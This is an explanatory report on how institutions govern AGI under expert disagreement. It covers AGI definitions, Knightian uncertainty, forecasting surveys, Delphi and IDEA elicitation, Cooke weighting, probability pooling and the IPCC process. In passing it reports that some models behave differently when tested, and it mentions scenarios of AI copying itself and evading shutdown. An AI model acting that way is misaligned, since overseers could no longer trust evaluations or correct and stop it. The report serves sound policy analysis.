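# Governing AGI when experts disagree: how institutions assess risk, decide and adapt

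## What does an institution need in order to govern AGI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) that matches or exceeds skilled humans across most cognitive work, such as writing software, planning research programmes and giving legal advice. Governing it means deciding who may build such systems, which tests are required before release, what safeguards the systems must have and when their makers should stop. Companies, governments and scientific bodies already make such decisions about existing systems, while experts disagree about how capable the next systems will be and how much harm they could do.

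Most of these decisions concern frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models (able to do many kinds of task) at or near the highest level of capability at the time. A rule that covers only frontier models therefore stops covering a model once it falls behind newer ones, even though it can still do as much harm as before. A model also differs from the system, or product, that a company builds on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026), a scientific review that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat interface, content filters and web access. Extra tools can change what a model can do, so an assessor has to decide whether to test the model or the system.

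### What counts as AGI

OpenAI's mission describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", but its chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI "not a super useful term". *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) quotes both statements in its account of a meeting of about 80 officials, security specialists and researchers at the US Capitol in September 2025. Speakers there also gave their own definitions. One described AGI as general mental labour in a quantity limited only by computing power. Another described it as machines able to deceive on such a scale that governments and armies could no longer trust their information. A third defined it as a system that greatly speeds up AI research.

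An institution's choice between these definitions affects which systems it regulates. Suppose a law requires an outside inspection before anyone releases an AGI. A system that does most of an AI researcher's job but gives poor legal advice would need inspection under the third speaker's definition but not under the one that opened this section. Such uneven ability is normal. Bengio and colleagues call present abilities "jagged" because leading models answer expert-level science questions but fail to count the objects in a picture. There may never be a single day on which everyone can agree that AGI has arrived.

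Many participants at the Capitol meeting wanted governments to drop the single label "AGI" and watch for particular abilities, such as automating research and development or working for long periods without supervision. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, co-hosted and funded the meeting, so the broad agreement there is weak evidence of opinion elsewhere. The proposal is still practical, however dangerous one thinks AGI is, because it gives officials something they can test for, which a label does not.

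Some rules use the amount of computing power used to train a model as a proxy for how powerful it is. This figure is fairly easy to check. But developers now also improve results by letting a trained model compute for longer before it answers, as Bengio and colleagues point out. A model below the threshold may therefore outperform one above it, so an institution that adopts such a definition has to keep it up to date.

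### Four tasks

Institutional capability is an organisation's ability to find out about a risk, judge it, act on the judgement and correct itself. Each of these tasks has its own requirements. Decisions made by several AI companies in 2025 illustrate them. The companies tested whether their new models could help a novice develop a biological weapon. The tests could not rule this out, and the companies released the models with additional safeguards.

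An institution needs access and skilled staff to assess an AI model. The companies that develop the models have both. They know what data went into training, what safety problems came up along the way and how the model did on internal tests, so an outsider who can only use the public chat window knows much less. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the United Nations General Assembly established in 2025, concludes in its preliminary report that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to understand rapid change and adapt their rules to it.

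Judging what test results mean is a separate skill. A model's correct answers about pathogens don't prove that a novice could produce one with its help, because the novice also needs materials and hands-on skill, and nobody knows well how much of an obstacle those still are. Good test scores can also hide risks. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm. The tuned models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their scores on standard tests hardly differed from those of more reliable models. An institution needs someone who knows both the subject matter (biology, in the 2025 case) and how far a given test can be trusted.

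The institution then needs a procedure for making the decision, which sets in advance who decides, how strong the evidence must be and what happens if the evidence is inconclusive, as it was here. It also needs legal authority if the decision is to bind anyone else. The companies needed no such authority because they were deciding about their own products. A ministry that looked at the same results and wanted to hold the models back would have needed a law that allowed it to.

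The last task, revising, requires a way to notice errors. The added safeguards may have been too weak, or they may have kept legitimate biologists from useful answers without improving safety. Incident reports, follow-up studies and protection for employees who speak up could reveal either mistake. Such records are thin at present, and Bengio and colleagues give this as one reason nobody can say how well current practices reduce risk.

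Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes a similar cycle for ministries, courts and agencies. Staff would track what models can do, sort each use by the kind of risk and by how far an error can be undone, agree beforehand which observations will trigger stricter controls, and review the whole arrangement every three or six months. Xavier based the scheme on published work and did not test it in any agency.

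### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

Insurers, too, act without knowing what will happen, and they manage well. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight explained why their position is special. He reserved "risk" for situations in which people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past records. He used "uncertainty" for situations in which the case at hand is so nearly unique that nobody can form such a group.

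If an insurer covers 10,000 similar houses and 20 burn down in an average year, the annual probability of a fire is 20/10,000, or 0.2%, per house. If a fire costs £200,000, the expected annual loss per house is 0.002 × £200,000 = £400, and a premium somewhat above that keeps the firm solvent. The insurer can set this premium without knowing which houses will burn.

There is no large record of earlier AGI projects from which to calculate the danger, but people still put numbers on it. Knight observed that people express an opinion as so many successes in so many trials, then regard it as they would any other probability. In ordinary business this does little damage, because a sensible person treats each decision as one of many and the errors partly cancel. Knight made an exception for decisions that stake a whole fortune or a life. A decision that risks an AGI catastrophe would fall under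 this exception, because there would be no later decisions to make up for the loss.

Without a record of past losses, experts can agree on what a safeguard costs and how large a loss it would prevent, yet disagree about whether to adopt it. Suppose a safeguard costs *C* and prevents a loss *L* that would otherwise occur with probability *p*. On average, the safeguard pays for itself if *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, or equivalently if *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. If, hypothetically, it costs one hundredth of the loss, an expert who puts *p* at 5% will want it and an expert who puts *p* at 0.1% will think it a waste. With houses, the two could check their estimates by counting fires. With AGI they have nothing to count, and whether anyone can usefully combine their estimates is a separate question.

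Knight also listed ways of coping with uncertainty. The main one is to group many cases together, as insurance does, but that fails for a one-off event. Three others on his list are still available: predicting better, gaining more control over what happens, and avoiding the most uncertain activities. Most proposals for governing AGI amount to one of these. Tests of a model's abilities are attempts at prediction, safeguards are attempts at control, and a pause in development is a form of avoidance.

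Later work on decision-making widened the idea. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, from the American research organisation RAND, defines deep uncertainty as a situation in which experts or stakeholders do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, what the probabilities are or how to value the possible outcomes. All three problems apply to AGI. Researchers disagree about whether present methods will keep producing more capable systems. Scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, summarised by Xavier, range from a plateau to an acceleration by 2030, and the organisation rules out neither. The probabilities are disputed for the reasons just given. Two ministers could also agree on the facts and the probabilities but disagree about how much medical progress to give up for a slightly smaller chance of disaster. Research may narrow the first two disagreements,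 but the third is a political choice that research cannot settle.

### The evidence dilemma

New technologies often have no track record, and regulators usually wait for one to develop. Two further difficulties make this approach harder with frontier models.

One requirement is speed. The UN panel reports that top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions written to be hard for general-purpose models, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. It also cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Major legislation typically takes years. If that trend held over a two-year legislative process, the length of task would grow about 11-fold at the slower rate and 64-fold at the faster one. The study covers only some kinds of programming, so it doesn't measure progress towards AGI in general. But even at the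 slower rate, legislators would be voting on rules for systems quite unlike the ones their experts had described at the start.

The other difficulty is that the companies being judged hold the best information. According to the UN panel, they largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share, although the law now requires some disclosures. Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold information, including trade secrets and security. Outsiders cannot simply repeat the work, because developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Frontier AI also has no equivalent of the rigorous assessments that, the panel notes, independent third parties carry out to a common standard for medicines and aircraft. Even the companies' own knowledge is limited, because some models can now distinguish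 a test from real use and may behave differently in each.

Bengio and colleagues call this predicament the evidence dilemma. They warn that acting early may entrench measures that are ineffective or harmful, while waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The UN panel emphasises the second risk. It writes that governments need evidence for consequential decisions, but "by the time the evidence exists, it might be too late to make ...". UN News (2026), the UN's news service, gave a milder version, in which the technology may have moved on before there is enough data. The difference matters because stale evidence is a reason to measure faster, whereas possible irreversible harm is a reason to act before the measuring is finished. Both scientific bodies describe the dilemma, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because Yoshua Bengio chairs the first and co-chairs the UN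 panel.

People who favour early restriction argue that some steps cannot be undone. For example, once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), nobody can recall them. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, took this side when the United Nations (2026) released the panel's report, warning that "the cost of waiting is rising". Those who think restriction is premature can point to the training-compute rules above, which were based on a measure that has since become a poorer guide to ability. They can add that slowing general-purpose AI also slows its use in medicine and research, and that these losses are real even though no one will report them as incidents.

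Neither argument applies equally to every risk. The harm from fraud and fake intimate images is already documented, so a government need not wait for proof of it. The dilemma arises where the evidence consists of laboratory studies and theory, as it does for many of the risks associated with AGI. The Federation of American Scientists reports wide support for "no-regrets" steps, which would be worth taking however fast AI develops: training officials, rehearsing emergencies, and opening channels through which companies can report trouble. These steps help an institution detect problems and respond to them, but they don't settle whether it should restrict anything.

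### Who does the work

Five kinds of body share the four tasks.

- Developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the models, run the first tests and decide on release.
- State testing institutes examine models on a government's behalf. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, has no power to ban one; its American counterpart is CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, formerly the US AI Safety Institute and officially CAISSI since autumn 2026.
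- Regulators can impose legal duties on developers, as the European Union does under its AI Act of 2024.
- Scientific panels, such as the UN's, review the evidence for governments and leave the choice of policy to them.
- Outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, test models or check a developer's claims from a position outside both company and state.

Developers come closest to having everything the tasks require, but they also lose sales when a release is delayed. In 2025, twelve developers published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models, but most such commitments remain voluntary. A testing institute may have the staff and model access it needs but lack the authority to stop a release, while a regulator with that authority may depend on others to tell it what a model can do. The UN panel calls the institutions for independent assessment "embryonic" and finds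 that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model.

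## What do experts disagree about, and can their estimates be combined?

A government that cannot assess a frontier model itself can still ask experts, and several organisations now regularly collect experts' forecasts. These experts disagree widely about when AGI will arrive, how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, and what would make a catastrophe less likely. An answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. Someone who expects AGI in 2029 may think it harmless, and two people who both put the risk of catastrophe at 10% may want opposite policies.

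### When will AGI arrive?

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey conducted from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute questions a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry, along with "superforecasters", who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This definition is more demanding than the one that opened this report.

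The median expert gave an 80% probability that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. Press accounts tend to omit the assumption, which matters because an expert who held both median views would give only a 40% chance (0.8 × 0.5) of AGI by 2050.

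The question also asks what a majority of the panel will think, which may differ from what will be true. The Forecasting Research Institute has already reworded its account of an earlier result to correct this confusion, according to a discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*. Critics had pointed out that the earlier question asked panellists to predict other people's judgements.

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed a much larger group since 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, presents the fourth round, which gathered answers in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, the project invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. It asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning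 machines that do every task better and more cheaply than humans. Respondents gave this a 50% chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2059 in 2022, by 2047 in 2023 and by 2042 in the latest.

The same survey also asked when every occupation could be fully automated, and the 50% date was 2098. Machines that do every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job, so the two dates ought to be close. The researchers who ran the survey do not know why they are 56 years apart. Quoting 2042 as "what AI researchers expect" therefore relies heavily on how one question was worded.

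The shortest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a small group known for its scenario *AI 2027*. It forecasts a narrower event, the "Automated Coder", which AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In that update Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028. The group does not always revise in the same direction. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) had put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then made the dates slightly earlier again. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) lists a further update, from November 2026, under the title "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027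 After All". (An intelligence explosion is a rapid run of improvements in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

Forecasts of an automated coder in 2028 and AGI in 2050 could both come true, since programming is only one occupation. The gap between these forecasters is therefore partly a difference of definition and partly a dispute about what follows once AI can do the programming. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the great majority of the institute's panel expected much less than the heads of AI companies were warning of.

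### How likely is a catastrophe?

AI Impacts asked respondents to estimate the chance that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Portfolio gives a median of 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and a mean of 18.3%, which is higher because a minority of respondents gave very high answers. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, cites the finding that a quarter of respondents said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more.

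Critics have complained for years about how AI Impacts words this question, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* repeated the complaint about the 2023 survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds that respondents that year received one of several versions, as well as a separate question about "extremely bad" outcomes. Three of the four wordings produced a median of 5% and the fourth 10%, so the figure doesn't depend on a single wording. The first survey, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), also had a median of 5% for extremely bad outcomes.

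It is harder to correct for differences between the people who chose to reply and those who didn't. Portfolio adds that AI Impacts thinks its sample probably contains too few researchers from the frontier companies, which now publish less at the venues the sample is drawn from.

Other surveys use "catastrophe" for something much smaller. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 272 experts, in late 2025, judged 18 of 24 risks to have more than a 10% probability of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 under business as usual. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so a severe cyberattack on banks could qualify without killing anyone. This 10% is not directly comparable with the 10% from AI Impacts, which is for the end of human control at any time.

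The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether argument would bring such estimates closer together. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast a range of threats to humanity, explained their reasoning and tried to persuade one another. By the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Summaries often include only the higher figure. *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, an article in the Australian trade publication IDM, is one example.

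Some experts decline to give a number, and a median of the estimates leaves them out. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers how likely extinction, or a comparable loss of control, is before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors in Gothenburg answered 60% to 80%, others thought the evidence very weak, and a third group said that nobody knows enough to make an estimate.

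### What would reduce the risk?

In the AI Impacts survey, 34% of researchers wanted AI to develop faster over the next five years, 29% preferred the current pace and 34% wanted it slower. The same researchers' median estimate of disaster was 10%. They agreed far more about research, with 72% in favour of more work on AI safety. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Because the two surveys were separate, the difference between them does not measure how far opinion has moved.

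Views on who should be in charge differ less. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues surveyed 120 AI experts and 400 registered American voters for *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024). More than half of each group wanted international treaties, intergovernmental organisations or NGOs to manage the risks, while about 15% of experts and 26% of voters would leave this to technology companies. Voters preferred slower AI development than experts did. The expert figures deserve caution because the team contacted 8,000 researchers to get 120 participants.

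A person's tolerance for risk also matters. Most of the national security professionals surveyed in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would accept for the sake of American leadership in AI.

Surveys can ask about remedies more precisely than "faster or slower". *Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists to rate 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security for importance and tractability, and multiplied the two ratings to rank the areas. In the study of 24 risks, the experts also re-estimated each risk assuming cost-effective countermeasures were in place. IDM reports that every estimate fell, but five stayed above 10%, including those for weapons and cyberattacks and for the concentration of power.

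### Why does the disagreement persist?

Murphy and colleagues attributed about half of the variation in their panel's forecasts to each expert's own uncertainty and about half to differences between experts. If the experts were unsure but did not disagree, nearly all of the variation would come from their own uncertainty.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, looked for the beliefs behind the differences by asking 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, about a tenth of those he wrote to, how far they agreed with nine statements. The answers fell into two clusters. People in the first saw AI as a tool. They thought that future systems would have no goals of their own, that we could always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. People in the second saw advanced AI as an agent that would come to protect itself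 and seek control. The first group also wanted AGI sooner than the second did.

Field then randomly assigned each participant one of four short texts. Three warned about AI or other powerful technologies, and the fourth was an ordinary news article for comparison. Participants' views hardly changed after reading the warnings, and the small shifts were statistically indistinguishable from chance. But the reading took five minutes or less, so this was a weak test of whether people can change their minds.

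Field's own explanation is that many sceptics don't know the safety literature, but the evidence for this is thin. He asked about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew the idea well or fairly well, and those who did were less inclined to call catastrophic risks overstated. But the correlation was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. It also doesn't establish that knowing the literature reduces scepticism, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field also recruited most of his safety researchers through the fellowship that funded the study.

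A longer exchange did little more to narrow the disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an "adversarial collaboration" at the Forecasting Research Institute, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants read each other's arguments and debated for about eight weeks in 2023. The worried group's median estimate of the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' median rose from 0.1% to 0.12%.

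The two sides mostly understood each other and had similar expectations for the next few years. They looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers would change someone's mind. The best one they found that would be resolved by 2030 was whether independent evaluators would find AI systems able to copy themselves and evade shutdown, but it explained only a small part of the gap between the two sides. Sceptics started from the view that large changes have usually happened slowly, and they wanted strong evidence for an exception. The worried group thought that a new kind of intelligent agent was itself such an exception. A few more years of evidence are unlikely to settle which starting point is right, so an institution that waits for experts to agree may wait a long time.

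### How have earlier forecasts turned out?

Experts' records on short-term forecasts might show whom to trust when they disagree about the distant future. In late 2024 and early 2025, 421 people forecast AI progress for the year ahead. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the actual results on five benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.

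| Benchmark | At the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Apart from the one on cybersecurity, these forecasts were good for a year of such fast progress. The forecasters were worse at predicting effects outside the laboratory. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse from "medium" to "high", which it did. One such miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since events with a 30% chance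 should happen three times in ten. They also expected the American public to become more worried than it did.

These forecasters were unusually bullish. Most were early in their careers and expected machines to surpass humans at everything by 2040. But less bullish groups have also underestimated AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI about a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it about 9%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced such results in July 2025. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts predicted that by the end of the year the best model would complete software tasks that take a human 3.4 hours, with 80% success. A model reached 3.1 hours on that measure while the survey was still open.

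None of this shows which expert to trust on AGI. Epoch AI found that people who expected machines to surpass humans by 2030 were about as accurate in their forecasts for 2025 as people who expected this to happen later. Someone can accurately predict next year's AI test scores and still be quite wrong about what those scores will lead to.

### Asking experts: Delphi and IDEA

An open meeting is a poor way for an institution to collect its own estimates from experts, because people defer to the senior person in the room and the first number mentioned tends to anchor the rest. Researchers at RAND devised the Delphi method in the 1950s to avoid these problems. Experts answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously. An organiser sends them a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and the experts answer again. The organiser stops after a fixed number of rounds, or when the answers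 settle, and reports the median and the spread. The study of 24 AI risks used three rounds.

Delphi hides who said what, but it can push people towards the middle simply because they see where the middle is. The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds a conversation and keeps the final answers private. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues (2018) set it out in *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol*.

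1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the question alone and gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best estimate, and a percentage for how sure they are that the truth lies between the first two.
2. **Discuss.** The group sees all the answers without names. A facilitator asks for reasons at both extremes and clears up different readings of the question.
3. **Estimate.** Everyone answers again in private. Nobody has to agree.
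4. **Aggregate.** The organiser combines the second answers, usually by a simple average.

Before the last step the organiser has to put the intervals on the same footing, since one expert may be 60% sure and another 90%. If *b* is the best estimate, *l* the lowest value, *c* the stated confidence and *s* the level the organiser wants, the adjusted lower bound is *b* − (*b* − *l*) × *s*/*c*, and the upper bound works the same way. Say an expert expects 40 serious AI incidents next year, between 30 and 60, and is 60% sure. At a 90% level the range becomes 40 − 10 × 1.5 = 25 to 40 + 20 × 1.5 = 70. (For the probability of a single event, experts give only a lower bound, an upper bound and a best estimate.)

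Most of the benefit comes from the second step. A facilitator who read the AI Impacts questions aloud would have quickly discovered that people did not mean the same thing by "every task" and "every occupation".

### Weighting experts by their record

Both methods normally count every expert equally. The mathematician Roger Cooke argued in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991) that experts' weights should depend on how well they perform. Studies of nuclear accidents, volcanic eruptions and many other subjects have since used his "classical model". The organiser adds "seed" questions, often ten or more, to the questions of interest. The organiser knows the answers to the seed questions, or soon will, but the experts do not. For each quantity, an expert gives three values that the truth has, respectively, a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

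These values divide the scale into four bins, into which the truth should fall with probabilities *p* = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). Let *s* be the shares of the *N* seed answers that actually fell into each bin. The distance between the two is

*D* = Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ),

where an empty bin counts as zero. The calibration score is

Cal = 1 − *F*(2*ND*),

where *F* is the cumulative chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Roughly, Cal is the probability that an expert whose stated percentages were correct would miss by this much through bad luck.

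An expert could be perfectly calibrated and useless, by giving enormous ranges. The second score, informativeness, therefore rewards concentrated answers. The organiser takes the range from *A* to *B* that covers all the experts' values and the true answer, extended by a tenth at each end, and calculates how far the expert's distribution departs from a flat one over that range. With *wᵢ* for the width of each bin, the score for one question is

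Inf = Σ *p*ᵢ ln(*p*ᵢ(*B* − *A*)/*w*ᵢ),

and the expert's score is the average over all seed questions. (For quantities that span several orders of magnitude, the organiser does this on a logarithmic scale.) An expert's weight is Cal × Inf, or zero if Cal falls below a chosen cut-off. The combined forecast is the average of the experts' distributions with these weights, scaled to add up to one.

Suppose two experts answer 20 seed questions. Expert A's bins contain 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true answers, which are the expected numbers, so *D* = 0 and Cal = 1. Expert B's bins contain 4, 6, 6 and 4, so eight answers fall outside B's 90% ranges when two should. For B, *D* ≈ 0.311, 2*ND* ≈ 12.4 and Cal ≈ 0.006. Even if B's ranges are so narrow that B scores 2 for informativeness against A's 1, B's weight is 0.012 and A's is 1, so B gets about 1% of the total weight.

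It is less clear that the weights work well on new questions. Critics, including the decision analyst Robert Clemen in 2008, objected that a method will look good on the questions used to set its weights. Colson and Cooke (2017) tested this objection in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, using 33 professional studies. They set the weights on 80% of the seed questions in each study, tested them on the remaining 20%, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weighting had a better combined score than equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen by chance about once in a thousand times. The gain came entirely from informativeness, where the weighted forecasts scored about twice as high. Their calibration on new questions was somewhat worse than that of the simple average, which is a drawback for an institution mainly worried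 about bad surprises. Cooke was also testing his own method.

There are plenty of seed questions about near-term AI developments, such as next year's benchmark scores, revenue or number of reported incidents, and a testing institute could start scoring its advisers on them now. No such questions exist for extinction, so the weights would be useful there only if experts who did well on the near-term questions were also better at judging extinction risk. The 2025 results give little reason to think they would be.

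### Combining 0.1% and 20%

Suppose an institution needs a single estimate of the chance of catastrophe and has two experts it cannot rank. One says 0.1% and the other says 20%, close to the two sides' final estimates in the 2023 debate. The arithmetic mean is (0.001 + 0.2)/2, or about 10%.

Another common rule takes the geometric mean of the odds, where the odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Here the odds are 0.001/0.999 ≈ 0.001001 and 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Their geometric mean is √(0.001001 × 0.25) ≈ 0.0158, which converts back to a probability of 0.0158/1.0158, or about 1.6%. The first rule gives a probability more than six times as high from the same two estimates. By the cost test from the first section, a safeguard that costs 5% of the loss it prevents is worth buying under the first rule but not under the second.

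The arithmetic mean suits someone who thinks that one of the two experts has the right picture of the world but cannot tell which. That person sees an even chance that the risk is 20%, which alone contributes 10 percentage points to the mean. The sceptic's level of confidence hardly affects the result. If the sceptic's estimate were 0.001% instead of 0.1%, the mean would still be about 10%.

The geometric mean of odds treats both numbers as estimates of one quantity, each off by some factor, and takes their midpoint on a logarithmic scale. With this method, the result depends heavily on how confident the sceptic is, and nobody can check the sceptic's number. Changing it from 0.1% to 0.001% lowers the result from 1.6% to 0.16%, and an estimate of exactly zero makes the result zero whatever anyone else thinks.

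New evidence also affects the two rules differently. Suppose an incident occurs that everyone agrees is ten times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not. Each expert's odds rise tenfold, and so does the geometric mean of those odds, which now gives a probability of 14%. The average of the experts' new probabilities, about 1% and 71%, is 36%. But someone who had adopted the earlier 10% average as their own estimate would now be at 53%. These last two figures differ because the incident is also evidence for the view of the expert who had expected trouble, and an average with fixed equal weights ignores this.

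Satopää and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, found that averaging on the odds scale worked better than a plain average for geopolitical questions with known outcomes, particularly when they pushed the result further from 50%. Forecasters on such questions each hold different information, so their combined estimate should be more certain than their individual ones. The AI experts in the 2023 debate had read the same arguments and drew different conclusions, so that reasoning applies poorly to them. I would not trust either figure on its own. An institution that publishes one should also publish the two inputs and the rule used to combine them.

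### Should such numbers inform policy?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that governments should not use estimates of extinction risk from AI at all. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they examine the possible ways to justify a forecast. There are no past cases of extinction by AI to draw on, and there is no theory of AI comparable to the one astronomers use to calculate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth. That leaves personal judgement, which they regard as a feeling expressed as a number.

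A good track record would be a reason to trust a forecaster's judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can build one up on very unlikely events. A simple calculation supports them. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 50 unrelated disasters a 1% chance, another gives each a 0.1% chance, and none of them happens. The first forecaster's estimates imply a 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 61% chance of that outcome, and the second's imply a 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 95% chance. The evidence therefore favours the second forecaster by a factor of only 1.6, although their estimates differ tenfold.

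They also argue that restrictions on what people may build are legitimate only if the state gives reasons those people could accept, and that an expert's private hunch is not such a reason. They prefer policies that make sense across the whole range of estimates, such as making society more resilient to attacks and accidents.

One reply is that a decision implies a probability even if nobody writes it down. A minister who refuses a safeguard that costs one hundredth of the loss it would prevent is acting as if the chance of needing it were below 1%. Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) defends giving numbers to one-off events because they state a degree of belief more exactly than "unlikely" or "quite possible" can. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this for private thinking and still deny that it gives a government grounds to compel anyone.

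If a 20% estimate of the risk is only a hunch, a 0.1% estimate is too, and the unreliability of such estimates is no reason to treat the risk as negligible. It also doesn't settle whether those who want to build AGI or those who want to restrict it should have to prove their case, which is much of what the two camps were already arguing about.

The surveys can be useful even if nobody believes the averages. They show how widely experts disagree, and the debates between forecasters show which observations would change the extent of that disagreement. A minister would learn more from these than from hearing one eminent scientist. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest against taking a single percentage and multiplying it by the value of the human future, which is how campaigners and companies are most tempted to use these figures.

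Low risk estimates can also mislead when people use them to argue against regulation. Readers of Hanania's essay pointed out that some optimistic forecasters probably expect governments to step in. If so, their low estimates depend on regulation. An institution can avoid this problem by asking every expert for two probabilities, one with the proposed rule in force and one without it.

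## What can a scientific panel say when its members disagree?

A survey can report each expert's answer separately, but the members of a scientific panel have to agree on shared wording. If they disagree about a sentence, they can weaken it until everyone accepts it, report the dispute, attach a degree of confidence, or let one person overrule the others. The choice depends largely on the panel's rules, and the usual model for those rules comes from climate science.

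### How the climate panel writes

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has completed six assessments of climate research since the United Nations set it up in 1988. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) describes the IPCC's process as a possible model for AI. Governments and organisations nominate experts, and a bureau chooses authors from the nominees based on their expertise and a balance of regions, sexes and disciplines. The authors work in three groups, which cover the physical science, impacts and adaptation, and limiting climate change. They assess published research and argue until they agree, without voting.

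Outside experts comment on a first draft, and experts and governments comment on a second. The authors have to respond to every comment. For the 2021 report on the physical science, 234 authors responded to more than 78,000 comments. Government delegates then review the Summary for Policymakers line by line with the authors present. Delegates can contest any sentence, but the authors can refuse a change that misrepresents the science. A government that has accepted each line will find it hard to disown the summary later.

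IPCC guidance from 2010 gives authors two scales for uncertainty. For the first, confidence, authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust and the agreement about it as low, medium or high, then combine the two ratings into a level from very low to very high. These levels do not stand for percentages. The second, likelihood, is for outcomes whose probability the authors think they can estimate. Its main terms are as follows:

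| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
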